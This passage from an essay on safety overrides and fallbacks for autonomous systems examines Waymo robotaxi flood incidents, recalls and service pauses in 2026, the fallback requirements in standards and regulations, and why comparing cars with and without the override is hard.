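The case of the Minecraft agent that left the water is fairly similar to an incident with a Waymo car in Texas. On 20 April 2026, the car, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio in late April. This was presumably the same car, though the recall report does not name the city.

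The monitor worked, but the software responded wrongly. On faster roads, it "may slow but not stop" after detecting water deep enough to carry the car away. Slowing is sensible for a puddle, since stopping abruptly for every wet patch at 40 mph would invite rear-end collisions, but the car needs to stop for water this deep. The recall report gives no cause, so it is unclear whether a learned planner or a hand-written rule kept the car moving.

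Waymo's immediate remedy, starting the same day, was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This override covers the whole fleet, using a forecast as its monitor and staying away as its fallback. It avoids the hard problem of judging water depth from a camera. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that a permanent remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it.

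On 20 May, despite restrictions introduced a month earlier, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the storm had flooded the city before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory, and that such advisories were only one of its inputs. When the paper asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main, Waymo did not answer. No weather monitor would detect that flood, so the car would have to respond on its own.

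A passenger's account in the same newspaper describes two of the failures that designers of overrides worry about most. Her taxi tried to pull over for safety, but this fallback took it into a flooded church car park, where it got stuck and an employee had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later the taxi drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped there for several minutes. That looks like a re-entry loop, although one passenger's account isn't enough to establish whether the software had retained anything from the first flood.

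Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and four Texas cities. The problem returned on 18 November 2026, when a storm gave central San Francisco its wettest 18 November since 1918. Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., by which time several cars were stuck. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports the mayor's count of at least five. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded intersection before staff got her car into the right-hand lane.

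These cars may have failed in the opposite way from the one in April. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that blocked intersections, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water. If the software stopped them deliberately, it had become more cautious, and the risk had moved from the car to the traffic around it. But CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car as disabled, so the water, rather than the software, may have stopped some of them.

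The following week Waymo stopped earlier, pausing its San Francisco Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the flooding expected from more storms and very high tides. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads". A false alarm under this policy means fewer trips, lost fares and some people looking for another ride. That is much less serious than a car in a creek, so a low threshold makes sense here, though it would be much harder to justify for an ambulance service.

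The reports do not include how many flooded roads the cars met and avoided. Five stranded cars would be a poor result out of ten encounters but a good one out of a thousand. The sequence of incidents still suggests which safeguards were inadequate, which a rate would not show. Waymo needed a working detector, a strong enough response, a safe place to stop and a sound decision about when to keep the fleet off the road, and each of the last three seems to have been lacking at different times in 2026.

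Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones followed a similar pattern. In May it paused freeway trips in four cities to improve its software. It later recalled its cars because driving through these zones at speed makes collisions more likely, as it acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, after further incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways everywhere.

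### What standards require of fallbacks

ASTM International's standard F3269, revised in 2021, describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft function too complex to verify by ordinary means. The design is essentially a Simplex switch, and engineers must assure its monitor, switch and recovery function to a level that suits the danger. The standard sets out the architecture, but the applicant chooses which hazards to guard against.

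United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a lane while a person remains available to take over. If the person does not respond to a request to do so, the car must stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². California's vehicle code requires an autonomous vehicle to be able to stop completely if its technology fails and no operator takes control.

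The power cut showed how weak the requirement to come to a complete stop is, because a robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light already meets it. Smith has argued for some years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Regulators have so far moved faster on the human support behind the fallback. Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds. CPUC staff (2026) also asked Waymo for its procedures to protect riders during operational disruptions, and the company supplied them in May. Neither the law nor the request limits how many cars may stop at once.

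### The comparison nobody has made

Waymo says that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the company's data from 170 million driverless miles also indicate that its cars are 13 times better than human drivers at avoiding crashes with pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, and they compare the whole system with people, so they don't separate the effect of the overrides from that of the learned policy.

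None of the deployments described here compared the same learned agent with and without its override. The emergency-braking studies varied the override, but the drivers were human. Loon varied the controller but kept the balloons' protection in place. The power cut and the floods show how fallbacks can go wrong, but there was no second fleet for comparison.

A large robotaxi company could collect enough data for a trial comparing cars with and without the override. Suppose a hazard causes one serious crash per million miles without the override, and the override halves that rate. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level would need about 47 million miles in each group, well within the distance that Waymo has already driven. But about 47 serious crashes would be expected in the group without the override and about half as many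 in the other, so no ethics board should approve the trial and no company would propose it.

A company can get part of the answer in safer ways. It can log every activation and simulate what the policy would have done without the override. Volvo did the reverse after the Tempe crash, simulating what the braking system would have done if it had not been switched off. A company can also count a new monitor's false alarms while the override is disconnected. When it adjusts a threshold, it can introduce the change in some cities first and compare them with the rest. All of these methods need records of activations, misses and distance driven for each version of the policy. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to tell supervisors even how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.
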